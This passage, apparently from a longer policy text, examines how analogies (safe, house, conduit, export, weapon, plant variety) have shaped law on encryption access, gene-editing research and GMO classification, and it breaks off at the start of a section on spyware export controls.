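| Encryption is like | What police may do with the source | What that suggests for encryption |
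|---|---|---|
| a car | Search it without a warrant if they have good reason to expect evidence; the state also requires registration and number plates | Users might have to register their keys |
| a conduit | Listen in with a special court order; since 1994 telephone companies have had to make this possible | Providers might have to build in access |
| a safe | Open it with a warrant, by force if necessary; nobody has to deposit the combination in advance | Police may try to break the encryption, but users need not make it easy |
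| a house | Enter with a warrant, except in emergencies and a few other cases | Compulsory escrow resembles giving the police a set of house keys |

Compulsory key escrow looks ordinary under the analogy in the table's first row but outrageous under the one in the last. Froomkin doubted that a law requiring every citizen to hand over their house keys so that police could enter secretly would survive "even cursory judicial review".

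Froomkin also expected two stock figures to influence judges. One is Big Brother, from George Orwell's *1984*, who stands for a state that watches everyone. The other is the conspirator, in the 1990s usually a drug kingpin or a terrorist, who plots where the police cannot see. Froomkin thought the government would propose compulsory escrow only after a great crime that encryption had plausibly helped to hide. The more closely the defendant resembled the conspirator, the less likely courts would be to strike the law down. Froomkin's evidence was that the government had won nearly every search-and-seizure case in the Supreme Court since President Reagan declared a war on drugs in 1982. But the Court also became more conservative in those years, which could explain that record. Even the attacks of September 2001 did not lead to an escrow law.

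### A key or a combination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone "to be a witness against himself" in a criminal case. Courts read this as protecting testimony, meaning the communication of what is in a person's mind. The protection does not cover physical evidence, so a suspect may have to give blood or fingerprints.

In *Doe v. United States* (1988), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the government can sometimes make a suspect surrender the key to a strongbox but cannot make the suspect reveal the combination to a wall safe. Stevens was dissenting, but the majority accepted the contrast, and the Court used it again in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). *Doe* was about a form authorising foreign banks to release records and *Hubbell* was about a subpoena for documents, so neither case involved a safe.

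A phone password, like a safe's combination, is in the suspect's memory, so being made to say it aloud looks like testimony. Police can avoid that by asking the suspect to type the password without revealing it. Typing it still communicates that the suspect knows it. Under *Fisher v. United States* (1976), however, an act like this does not count as testimony if the facts it implies are a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the government learns almost nothing it did not already know.

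Courts disagree about which facts must be a foregone conclusion. Suppose a shop's camera filmed the suspect unlocking the phone. Some courts require the government to know only that the suspect has the password, so the film would be enough and the suspect would have to enter it. Others require the government to know which files are on the phone, which the film doesn't show, so the suspect could refuse.

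In applying the exception, the highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have considered only what the government already knows about the password. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the Indiana Supreme Court have considered what it knows about the files. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2019, by four votes to three, that the exception does not apply to passwords at all. New Jersey's reached the opposite result in 2020 by the same margin, so suspects with locked phones have different rights in the two states.

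Courts have disagreed even about fingerprint locks, though a thumb is more like a key than a combination. Minnesota's Supreme Court and the federal Ninth Circuit treated it like a key. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, reasoning that a man who unlocked a phone with his thumb on police orders had revealed that he controlled it and knew how to open it. The US Supreme Court had declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021 and had not settled these questions when the Washington court ruled.

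In 2008 the English Court of Appeal compared an encryption password to the key to a locked drawer, which exists regardless of what its owner wants. Under British law, a suspect who refuses a lawful demand for a password can go to prison.

The American rule against forcing suspects to reveal a safe's combination hindered the police very little, because they could drill the safe open. They may have no way to break strong encryption, so the same rule can decide whether anyone ever sees the evidence.

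### Where the safe comparison breaks down

In *Law, Metaphor, and the Encrypted Machine*, Gill (2018) judges such comparisons by their technical accuracy and legal implications. The comparisons include the safe, the locked container, the car trunk, the shredded letter, the untranslatable book and the unsolvable puzzle.

A safe surrounds papers that anyone can read once it is open, whereas encryption changes the data itself. Police who copy an encrypted phone's storage have all the data but cannot read it, much as if they held a shredded letter. The warrant entitles them to the scraps, but an order to piece the letter together would make the suspect produce a document for the prosecution. If the data is like a book in a language that only the suspect reads, an order to translate it looks even more like compelled testimony. If it is like a puzzle, the police may work on it for as long as they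 like, but the suspect has no obvious duty to help.

These alternatives favour the suspect more than the safe does, but they also mislead. Unlike translating a book, typing a password takes no skill or judgement, and the machine then restores the original exactly, which is more like turning a key.

One part of a phone does work like a safe. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer could try quickly. An iPhone therefore combines the passcode with a secret built into its hardware, so guesses have to be made on the phone itself. Its software slows the guesses down and can erase the data after ten failures. Apple wrote that software and can change it, so police who cannot get the passcode from the suspect may turn to the manufacturer.

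### Can there be a key for the police alone?

A locksmith can drill one safe without weakening any others, but a software maker ships the same design to everyone. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and fourteen other security researchers argued that building in access for the police would put all users at risk. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal make a new key for each session and then discard it, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Police access would require some lasting way in. It would also make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain mistakes, and create a store of keys that criminals and foreign spies could try to steal.

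That last danger has become real. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

Supporters of lawful access reply that encryption has created a new kind of container that, unlike a safe, no warrant can open. James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned in 2014 that investigators were "going dark". Some computer scientists add that nobody has proved secure access to be impossible, and several have tried to design it. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) surveys their proposals.

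In Stefan Savage's design, the phone stores the means of unlocking it. The police must have physical possession of the phone, wait for a fixed period and get the manufacturer's cooperation. The phone then displays a notice that someone has tried to open it. Nobody could use this method remotely or on thousands of phones at once. The software designer Ray Ozzie proposed a similar scheme without the waiting period or the notice. The cryptographer Eran Tromer quickly found an attack on Ozzie's scheme. A criminal steals a victim's phone, builds a decoy that shows the victim's unlocking request, and lets the police seize the decoy. When the police type in the code that the manufacturer sends, the decoy passes it to the criminal, who can then unlock the victim's phone.

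Much of the argument concerns the manufacturer's key. Savage compares it with the key that a company already uses to approve software updates. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, objects that a company approves updates perhaps once a month, but police requests would arrive daily. He adds that more employees would need to handle the key. Mayank Varia suggests processing the requests on the same schedule as updates, which answers part of the objection.

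Messages are a harder case than stored data because the police usually want to read them remotely. In 2021, Green and two colleagues proposed a system that encrypts a second copy of each message for the police. This copy opens only with a judge's authorisation and proof that the authorisation has been recorded in a public ledger. A corrupt judge and police force could still abuse the system, but they would leave a trace. Charles Wright and Varia would instead make every message breakable, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more up front and then between a thousand and a million dollars for each break. That would discourage mass surveillance, but it would not require a warrant, and a hostile government could pay as easily as the FBI.

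According to Monteiro, researchers on both sides agree that none of these designs is ready for the billions of people who own smartphones. Monteiro also argues that even a perfect design would oblige people under no suspicion to carry a device made for police access. Opponents have mostly made a different objection, that police access makes everyone less secure. A secure enough design would answer that objection, and so might accepting a slightly insecure design in exchange for much stricter limits on warrants. Froomkin's house keys capture Monteiro's objection better than the safe does, because people ordered to leave a key at the police station would probably still object even if the station had an excellent lock.

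### Back doors and master keys: Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The police recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work. He was dead and his employer, which owned the phone, agreed to a search, so the Fifth Amendment was not at issue. The FBI could not guess the passcode without risking the data, and in February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without the limits on passcode guesses.

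The government relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue orders to carry out their decisions. Apple replied that the Act did not authorize the order the government sought and that complying would burden the company too much. It also argued that code is speech, as Bernstein and Junger had in the 1990s, and that the government may not compel anyone to write it.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly called the software a back door and compared it to a "master key, capable of opening hundreds of millions of locks". *Backdoor* (Jenner, 2018) examines the first metaphor. The back door of a restaurant is an ordinary entrance for staff who have the key, a meaning that should suit a government asking for authorised access. But doing something "by the back door" also means doing it deceitfully, and in computing a back door is often a tool for hackers. Opponents of the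 officials therefore use the word as often as they can, while officials avoid it. Comey, for example, said that the FBI wanted to use the front door.

The master key analogy was partly accurate. The order called for software that would run only on one phone. But Apple could have adapted the software to another phone by changing an identifier, and the government was already asking a court in Brooklyn for help with a different iPhone.

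Apple's allies also compared phone security to infrastructure that the whole country relies on. Landau told Congress in 2016 that banks, public services and ordinary people all depend on the same protections, so the choice was between two kinds of security, not between security and privacy. Monteiro thinks this argument helped the officials' opponents, because officials have the advantage when the debate sets only privacy against security. By then, some intelligence officials were also defending strong encryption.

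No higher court ruled on these questions. In March 2016 the FBI withdrew, saying that a third party had helped it get into the phone, which was in effect like drilling a safe. Police forces now buy commercial tools to unlock phones, and many critics of built-in access accept this as the lesser evil, although the tools can leak too. The FBI later cut its estimate of the number of phones it could not open from about 7,500 to between 1,000 and 2,000.

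### The British order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even if a court orders it to. In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Britain issues these notices under a law on telecommunications operators, so in Froomkin's terms it was treating iCloud as a conduit.

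*The Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February. Apple withdrew the feature for new British users on 24 February and did not build the access, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) by FIPR, a British research foundation. FIPR describes the order as covering users worldwide. Computer Weekly reported from a court document that it covered all iCloud data, not just the specially protected backups, though the court was working from "assumed facts" because the order was secret.

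American officials objected, and in August 2025 they announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. That autumn the *Financial Times* reported a new order, limited to British users. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, said the limit "doesn't make it any better" and called the demand a back door. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, also called it a back door when Apple brought a second legal challenge in 2026.

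On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about secret surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple an encryption notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had refused to acknowledge it for almost two years. The judges found no proof that admitting its existence would harm national security. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says a hearing on that question is likely in the first half of 2027.

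The European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) should matter then. The court held that Russia could not make a messaging service keep the ability to decrypt its users' messages, because that would weaken protection for everyone. Britain belongs to the same human rights convention. Its lawyers can argue that an order confined to British accounts would not weaken anyone else's protection, and Apple can answer that it has no way to build access to those accounts without putting other users at risk.

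### Scanning messages in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring online services to look for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control". A service can search encrypted messages without breaking the encryption by scanning on the phone itself, a technique called client-side scanning. Before a picture leaves the phone, software compares it with a database of known abuse images. Apple announced such a system for photos in 2021 and later abandoned it.

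The safe comparison does little to help opponents of software that scans files on a phone before they are encrypted, since the lock stays shut. The software is more like an inspector who looks at each paper before its owner puts it in the safe. Child protection groups can fairly say that it leaves encryption intact, but a group of security researchers argued in 2021 that it is still bulk interception, carried out on everyone's own device.

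The member states dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025. A temporary law allowing companies to scan voluntarily lapsed in April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it. Governments revived it in July. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

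Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law. The Council of the EU's June note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records a provisional agreement that the law would cover encrypted services but not require them to decrypt data or create access to it. The note also lists "cybersecurity measures" among the things the law must not weaken. Apple's allies likewise argued against weakening security in 2016.

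That protection is now in doubt. According to the German Bar Association, Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could let companies scan on the device. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the warning and a leaked document on the talks. Parliament wants searches of specific suspects instead. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), a former member of that parliament who campaigns against the plan, cites an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists oppose indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December 2026, though Reuter considers that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages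 will remain in force until April 2028.

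## Is gene editing like making weapons, publishing research or breeding plants?

Gene editing is a technique that laboratories use on both crops and viruses, so it has led to two separate arguments about what it resembles, whereas the encryption disputes were about one kind of product. Security officials have asked whether risky biological research is closer to building a weapon or to publishing a paper. Food regulators have asked whether an edited plant is a genetically modified organism (GMO) or just a new variety.

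Gene editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually holds the instructions for a protein. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, dates from 2012. A scientist designs a short guide molecule that matches about twenty letters of the target gene, and a protein called Cas9 cuts the DNA there. The cell then repairs the cut, often with small mistakes, and a few missing letters can be enough to switch the gene off. If the scientist also supplies a piece of DNA as a pattern, the cell may copy it into the gap. Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place because the guide matches a similar stretch elsewhere.

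Biologists could change genes long before gene editing. Since the 1970s, genetic engineers have inserted whole genes, often from other species, with less control over where the genes end up. Even more crudely, plant breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep whichever mutants look useful.

### Editors and scissors

Most people learn about gene editing through a metaphor. Business Insider's *The US intelligence chief added gene editing to a list of threats* describes it as a way to "cut and paste" DNA, and the headline groups it with North Korea's nuclear weapons.

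*"Editing" Genes* (2015), by Meaghan O'Keefe and colleagues, analysed a set of texts about CRISPR and argued that comparing the technique to editing a text makes it seem more precise and better understood than it is. An editor knows what a sentence means and can undo a correction, whereas geneticists often don't know everything a gene does, and a person born from an edited embryo may pass the change on to children. The study was a close reading and didn't test readers' responses, so it is evidence of what the metaphor suggests, not of what readers conclude from it.

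The "molecular scissors" metaphor leaves out the repair. Cas9 only cuts the DNA, and much of the uncertainty about the result comes from how the cell then repairs it.

In *A CRISPR New World* (2017), Weisberg, Badgio and Chatterjee gave about 2,500 Americans descriptions of human genetic modification that used different words for it, including "editing". The choice of word made little difference to how favourably people judged the technology. This is only one survey, and reading one description may have less effect than years of headlines, but the result does not support the idea that a friendlier word wins people over.

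### The bird-flu papers as publications

The security dispute began before CRISPR, over experiments that used older methods. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of them after contact with birds, and nobody knew whether it could spread easily among mammals. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result, sent his to *Nature*.

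The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both H5N1 studies. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, notes that the recommendation was only advice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers back.

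According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals accepted redaction in principle, but only if the government found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. American export rules exempt published research and research intended for publication. If researchers withheld details for security reasons, the exemption would no longer cover those details, and sending them to a flu laboratory in Asia could count as an export of controlled technology. CTV News reported that the law would have made sharing the redacted data impossible and that, according to one board member, the board would have preferred to stand by its advice to redact. In practice, the board had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and releasing them to almost no one.

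In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the studies and advised full publication. The researchers revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met again at the end of March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. This is close to the American rule on prior restraint, because the person who wants to suppress the paper has to make the case.

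The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It also saw benefits for monitoring the virus in the wild, and worried that countries with the disease would resent the United States, which did not have it, for withholding information about it. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and would be directly useful to someone planning harm. They also thought health agencies could not use the findings quickly, because their monitoring could not detect a newly contagious strain before it spread.

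Both camps treated the manuscripts as publications and applied the same test, but they disagreed about what the virus could do and how soon anyone would benefit. The analogy to publishing could not settle either question. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The same paper as an export

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as goods. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). No one in Europe had previously needed such a permit to submit a scientific paper. Fouchier at first refused to apply. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding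 the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the permit in April.

Some Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper, but no Dutch law let them do it. EU rules on dual-use goods already covered technology connected with dangerous pathogens, so officials turned to export law. An outline of the case hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), describes the export licence as the only instrument the government could see. Officials treated publication as an export because that gave them legal power, not because they had first judged the two to be alike.

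The EU rules exempt basic research but not applied research. Fouchier called the work basic, though on other occasions he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) gives the court's reasoning: publishing without a permit would have broken European law against the spread of biological weapons. Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had no grounds for complaint because it had received its licence, so the Haarlem court should never have heard the case. The case left undecided whether a scientific article can be an export.

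Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, said the comparison fails because a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers abroad would have the article within minutes. Fouchier had already described the results in Malta, and scientists cannot apply for a licence to talk about their work in a bar. American officials had faced the same difficulty when they let Phil Karn export a book of code but not a disk containing the same code. Still, most Dutch scientists concluded in 2015 that they had to keep applying for licences.

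Van der Bruggen and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted an independent commission to advise researchers from the funding stage onwards, because anything dangerous has already been made by the time a manuscript exists. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014 and kept the work with its own export and biosecurity offices.

### Genome editing among the weapons

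On 9 February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee his annual threat assessment. ABC7 News reported that it listed genome editing for the first time under "Weapons of Mass Destruction and Proliferation", the chapter that also covered North Korea's nuclear program and Syria's chemical weapons. Clapper was concerned that the technique was cheap and spreading fast, and that countries with looser standards might make harmful organisms with it, by accident or on purpose.

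The listing surprised some specialists. Piers Millett, a bioweapons expert then at the Wilson Center in Washington, told *MIT Technology Review* that making a biological weapon still required mastery of many technologies. Editing is only one of the steps and isn't always necessary, since Fouchier and Kawaoka had modified flu viruses without CRISPR. Most CRISPR experiments also aim to find out what a gene does, unlike a chemical shell, which is made to hurt people.

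Clapper's defenders can fairly reply that the heading also included proliferation, which covers the means of making weapons as well as the weapons. Centrifuge parts count, even though they are also useful for power stations. Intelligence assessments are meant to flag risks early. But the press shortened the heading to "weapon of mass destruction", and most people heard that version.

The label had little visible effect on the law. Nobody needed a munitions licence for CRISPR afterwards, and hobbyists could still order kits by post. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced $65 million for research into controlling and reversing gene edits, but it had begun planning that program for other reasons.

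### Asilomar as a model

Biologists' own precedent began in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk and to put off the most dangerous experiments. The NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. No outbreak followed, the NIH loosened the rules as scientists gained experience, and "Asilomar" became shorthand for scientists regulating themselves responsibly.

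In January 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, joined a small meeting in Napa, California, on editing human embryos. Eighteen participants then wrote in *Science* that the subject needed open discussion and that any attempt to make edited babies should be strongly discouraged. An international summit that December reached a similar position. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Baltimore called this a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. A Chinese court later sentenced He to prison.

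The conditions that made Asilomar work in 1975 had changed by 2015, although the subject, the kind of meeting and some of the people were the same. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists concerned in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, while many now had commercial ties. In the 1970s only a few laboratories had the skills, and most of them depended on government grants. A pause that relies on scientists knowing each other and sharing a funder is harder to keep when thousands of laboratories can do the work.

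Other critics thought the original Asilomar conference was itself a poor model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that it had succeeded by narrowing the question to laboratory hazards that scientists could manage. Its organisers had left biological warfare and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. The paper warned that using Asilomar as the template for human gene editing would again let scientists decide which questions the public could ask.

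In *CRISPR as Agent* (2018), Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, compared the metaphors in Berg's 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement with those in the 2015 article and summit statement. The older texts presented scientists as people choosing whether to go ahead, while the newer ones tended to present the technology as acting by itself. Ceccarelli concluded that the newer framing made it harder to hold anybody responsible, even in texts that the press was likening to Berg's letter. Four documents are a small sample, but they are the right ones for this comparison.

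The NIH is now replacing the rules that came out of Asilomar. In August 2026 it proposed a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, not only organisms with recombinant or synthetic DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. NIH (2026) invited comments until 19 October.

### What Washington will not pay for

The bird-flu papers also popularized the term "gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or give it new abilities. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of this work on influenza and two coronaviruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. After the Covid-19 pandemic, suspicion of American-funded research in Wuhan kept the issue in public debate. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced that reviews would cover more research, though less than proposed in an earlier draft that had alarmed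 many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

That policy hardly had time to operate. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to write a replacement policy within months. By September they had missed the deadlines and had not published one. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts until August, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that this was very disappointing.

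The replacement came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research counts as dangerous if it is capable of causing significant harm to society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Work that could have such an outcome may still get funding after a review by a new independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

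The definition does not list pathogens or depend on the technique. The ban applies whether a laboratory makes a virus more transmissible with CRISPR or with the methods of 2011. This definition is harder to evade than a list because it covers new methods and little-known viruses. It is also harder to apply, since an official has to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has done, and Fouchier's team had not expected its own experiment to succeed.

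Scientists have mostly complained about this uncertainty. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy far too loosely or far too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the categories are broad enough to stop work the country needs in an outbreak. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful research. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

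The U.S. government restricts this research by refusing to fund it, rather than by applying weapons or publication rules. This avoids a fight over prior restraint, so the government suggests only that journal editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. Grant conditions can go further, because a researcher's plan for reducing risk may include limits on sharing information and a warning to publishers before submission. A company can still use its own money for experiments the government won't fund, subject to separate rules on handling listed pathogens and on exports. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Universities that take federal life-science money must at least report privately funded work of this kind every year.

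Much of the system is not yet in place. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and elsewhere gives department heads until mid-January 2027. By early December no agency appeared to have published any guidance. The suspension from May 2025 stays in force until the guidance and the review body exist, so even work that the policy would allow after review cannot go ahead.

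A smaller measure more closely resembles nuclear controls. On 13 November the NIH announced that laboratories with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow its screening policy. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* gives the deadline as 13 July 2027, with a later date for benchtop machines that make DNA. The NSA's attempt to treat ciphers like atomic secrets failed partly because ciphers, unlike atomic weapons, don't require uranium. Biologists need materials as well as published research, and governments can monitor the sellers, at least while most laboratories order their DNA instead of making it.

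### An edited plant is a GMO, or it isn't

In farming, the argument has been over whether to group gene-edited plants with plants that have inserted genes or with plants that breeders have mutated with radiation or chemicals. The EU's 2001 law on GMOs, written before gene editing arrived, required a risk assessment, authorisation and labels for plants with inserted genes. It also counted the mutated plants as GMOs but exempted them because people had grown them safely for decades.

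A French union of small farmers, the Confédération paysanne, brought the question to court with several allied groups. In January 2018 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Michal Bobek, argued that the exemption could also cover new forms of mutagenesis. In July the court disagreed, holding that edited organisms are GMOs and that the exemption protects only methods with a long safety record. Many biologists found the outcome perverse, since irradiation scatters unknown changes through a plant's DNA while an edit may alter a few known letters. But the judges were comparing how long each method had been used safely, not how it changed the DNA, and in that respect editing did resemble the insertion of genes.

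American regulators asked whether a breeder could have produced the same plant. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture told a Pennsylvania scientist that its rules did not cover a mushroom he had edited to brown more slowly. In 2020 it exempted plants in general if they had a single change that conventional breeding could achieve, such as a small deletion or a swap of one DNA letter. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified.

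In December 2024 a federal judge in California threw out the 2020 rule after farm and environmental groups sued. The judge ruled that the department had not adequately explained its exemptions, or why it had dropped a plan to use its powers over noxious weeds, but did not find edited plants dangerous. The decision brought back the older rules, which depend mainly on whether a plant contains DNA from a plant pest or could itself be a pest. Many edited plants contain no such DNA, so the ruling did not subject them to European-style GMO regulation, but breeders went back to asking the department case by case.

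The EU has since changed its position. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out a regulation, adopted on 17 June 2026, that divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once their status has been checked, these plants are exempt from most GMO rules. All other plants made with these techniques are in category 2 and remain subject to the GMO rules. The European Commission says the regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the 2018 position holds.

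Take a wheat plant in which a short deletion has disabled one of the plant's own genes, leaving no foreign DNA behind.

| Place and period | Legal treatment | What the breeder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, until July 2028 | GMO | Pass a risk assessment, get authorisation, label the food |
| EU, from July 2028 | Category 1, if it meets the criteria | Have the status verified, enter the variety in a public database, label the seed |
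| United States, 2020 to 2024 | Exempt, like a conventional variety | Nothing; could ask for written confirmation |
| United States, since December 2024 | Regulated only if it may be a plant pest | May ask the department whether the rules apply |
| England, since November 2025 | "Precision bred" | Notify the government and get clearance for food use |

### How much the category explains

The wheat is the same plant in every row, so its biology cannot explain the differences. The legal category clearly influenced the 2018 ruling. The judges were interpreting a definition from 2001, when nobody was editing wheat, and they reached a result the court's own adviser had argued against. The EU then took five years to propose a change and eight to adopt one. In a survey by Euroseeds, the seed industry's association, many breeding companies said they had stopped or cut back work on editing after the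 ruling. The association wanted the law changed, but companies facing the cost of a GMO application could be expected to cut back in this way.

Interests better explain why the categories first differed and why Europe's later changed. American farmers grew GMOs on most of their maize and soybean land, and the country exported the harvest. Few European farmers grew any, and many shoppers distrusted assurances about food after the mad cow crisis of the 1990s, so strict rules cost European producers little. By the 2020s, European breeders wanted to use gene editing. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes the farm organisations Copa and Cogeca calling the new law a landmark, and one of its supporters in Parliament defending it on grounds of competitiveness and food security. Feed manufacturers also lobbied for it. England's farms and shoppers had not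 changed when it dropped the EU's approach soon after leaving the Union. It did so because its government no longer needed the agreement of the other member states.

The details of the 2026 law also look more like a bargain than a conclusion drawn from comparing gene editing with breeding. If the test is whether breeding could have produced the plant, an edit that makes a crop tolerate a herbicide should qualify for category 1 whenever breeders could have obtained the same change, as they have in several crops. But the regulation puts all edited plants that tolerate herbicides in category 2, along with those that produce a known insecticide. It also bars organic farmers from using category 1 plants, although it treats these plants as equivalent to conventional ones. Organic growers had good reason to insist on this ban, because they sell partly on being free of genetic engineering.

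Critics reject the equivalence between category 1 plants and conventionally bred ones. The French group Inf'OGM notes that category 1 plants still meet the EU's definition of a GMO, which legislators did not change, and that a special act exempts them from most of the rules for GMOs. France's food safety agency questioned whether the proposed criteria, including a limit of twenty changes per plant, had a sound scientific basis. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the reform as a shift from regulating how a plant was made to regulating its final genetic make-up. That is true of the approval of new crops, but the organic ban and the seed labels still depend on how the breeder made the plant.

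Shoppers may not distinguish between gene-edited and genetically modified food as legislators do. Aaron Shew and colleagues, in *CRISPR versus GMOs* (2018), asked people in the United States, Canada, Australia, France and Belgium what they would pay for rice made by each method. Respondents valued edited and genetically modified rice about equally, and both well below conventional rice. The choices were hypothetical, and people usually pay more attention to price in a shop than in a survey. But the answers were similar in countries whose regulators had reached opposite conclusions. From 2028, European shoppers will not be able to tell from the label whether bread is made from category 1 wheat.

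## Are surveillance tools weapons, police equipment or ordinary software?

Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but both phones have to display it in readable form, and commercial spyware takes advantage of this. A company sells a government agency a program that secretly takes control of a chosen phone, copies its messages and photos, and can switch on the microphone and camera. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. "One-click" spyware infects a phone when its owner taps a link, while "zero-click" spyware needs no action from the owner.

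Spyware can help detectives find a kidnapper or help an autocrat follow a journalist. NSO describes its product as a tool against terrorism and crime, while human rights groups describe spyware as a weapon. Many programmers have pointed out that it works much like the software they write to test security.

### A definition that caught the defenders

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners found that Western companies had sold surveillance systems to several of the governments suppressing protests. According to Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016), the European Union restricted some exports in 2011, and President Obama authorised sanctions on suppliers to Iran and Syria in 2012. Britain and France then proposed using conventional arms control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had tightened encryption controls in 1998. It had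 41 member states by 2013 and now has 42.

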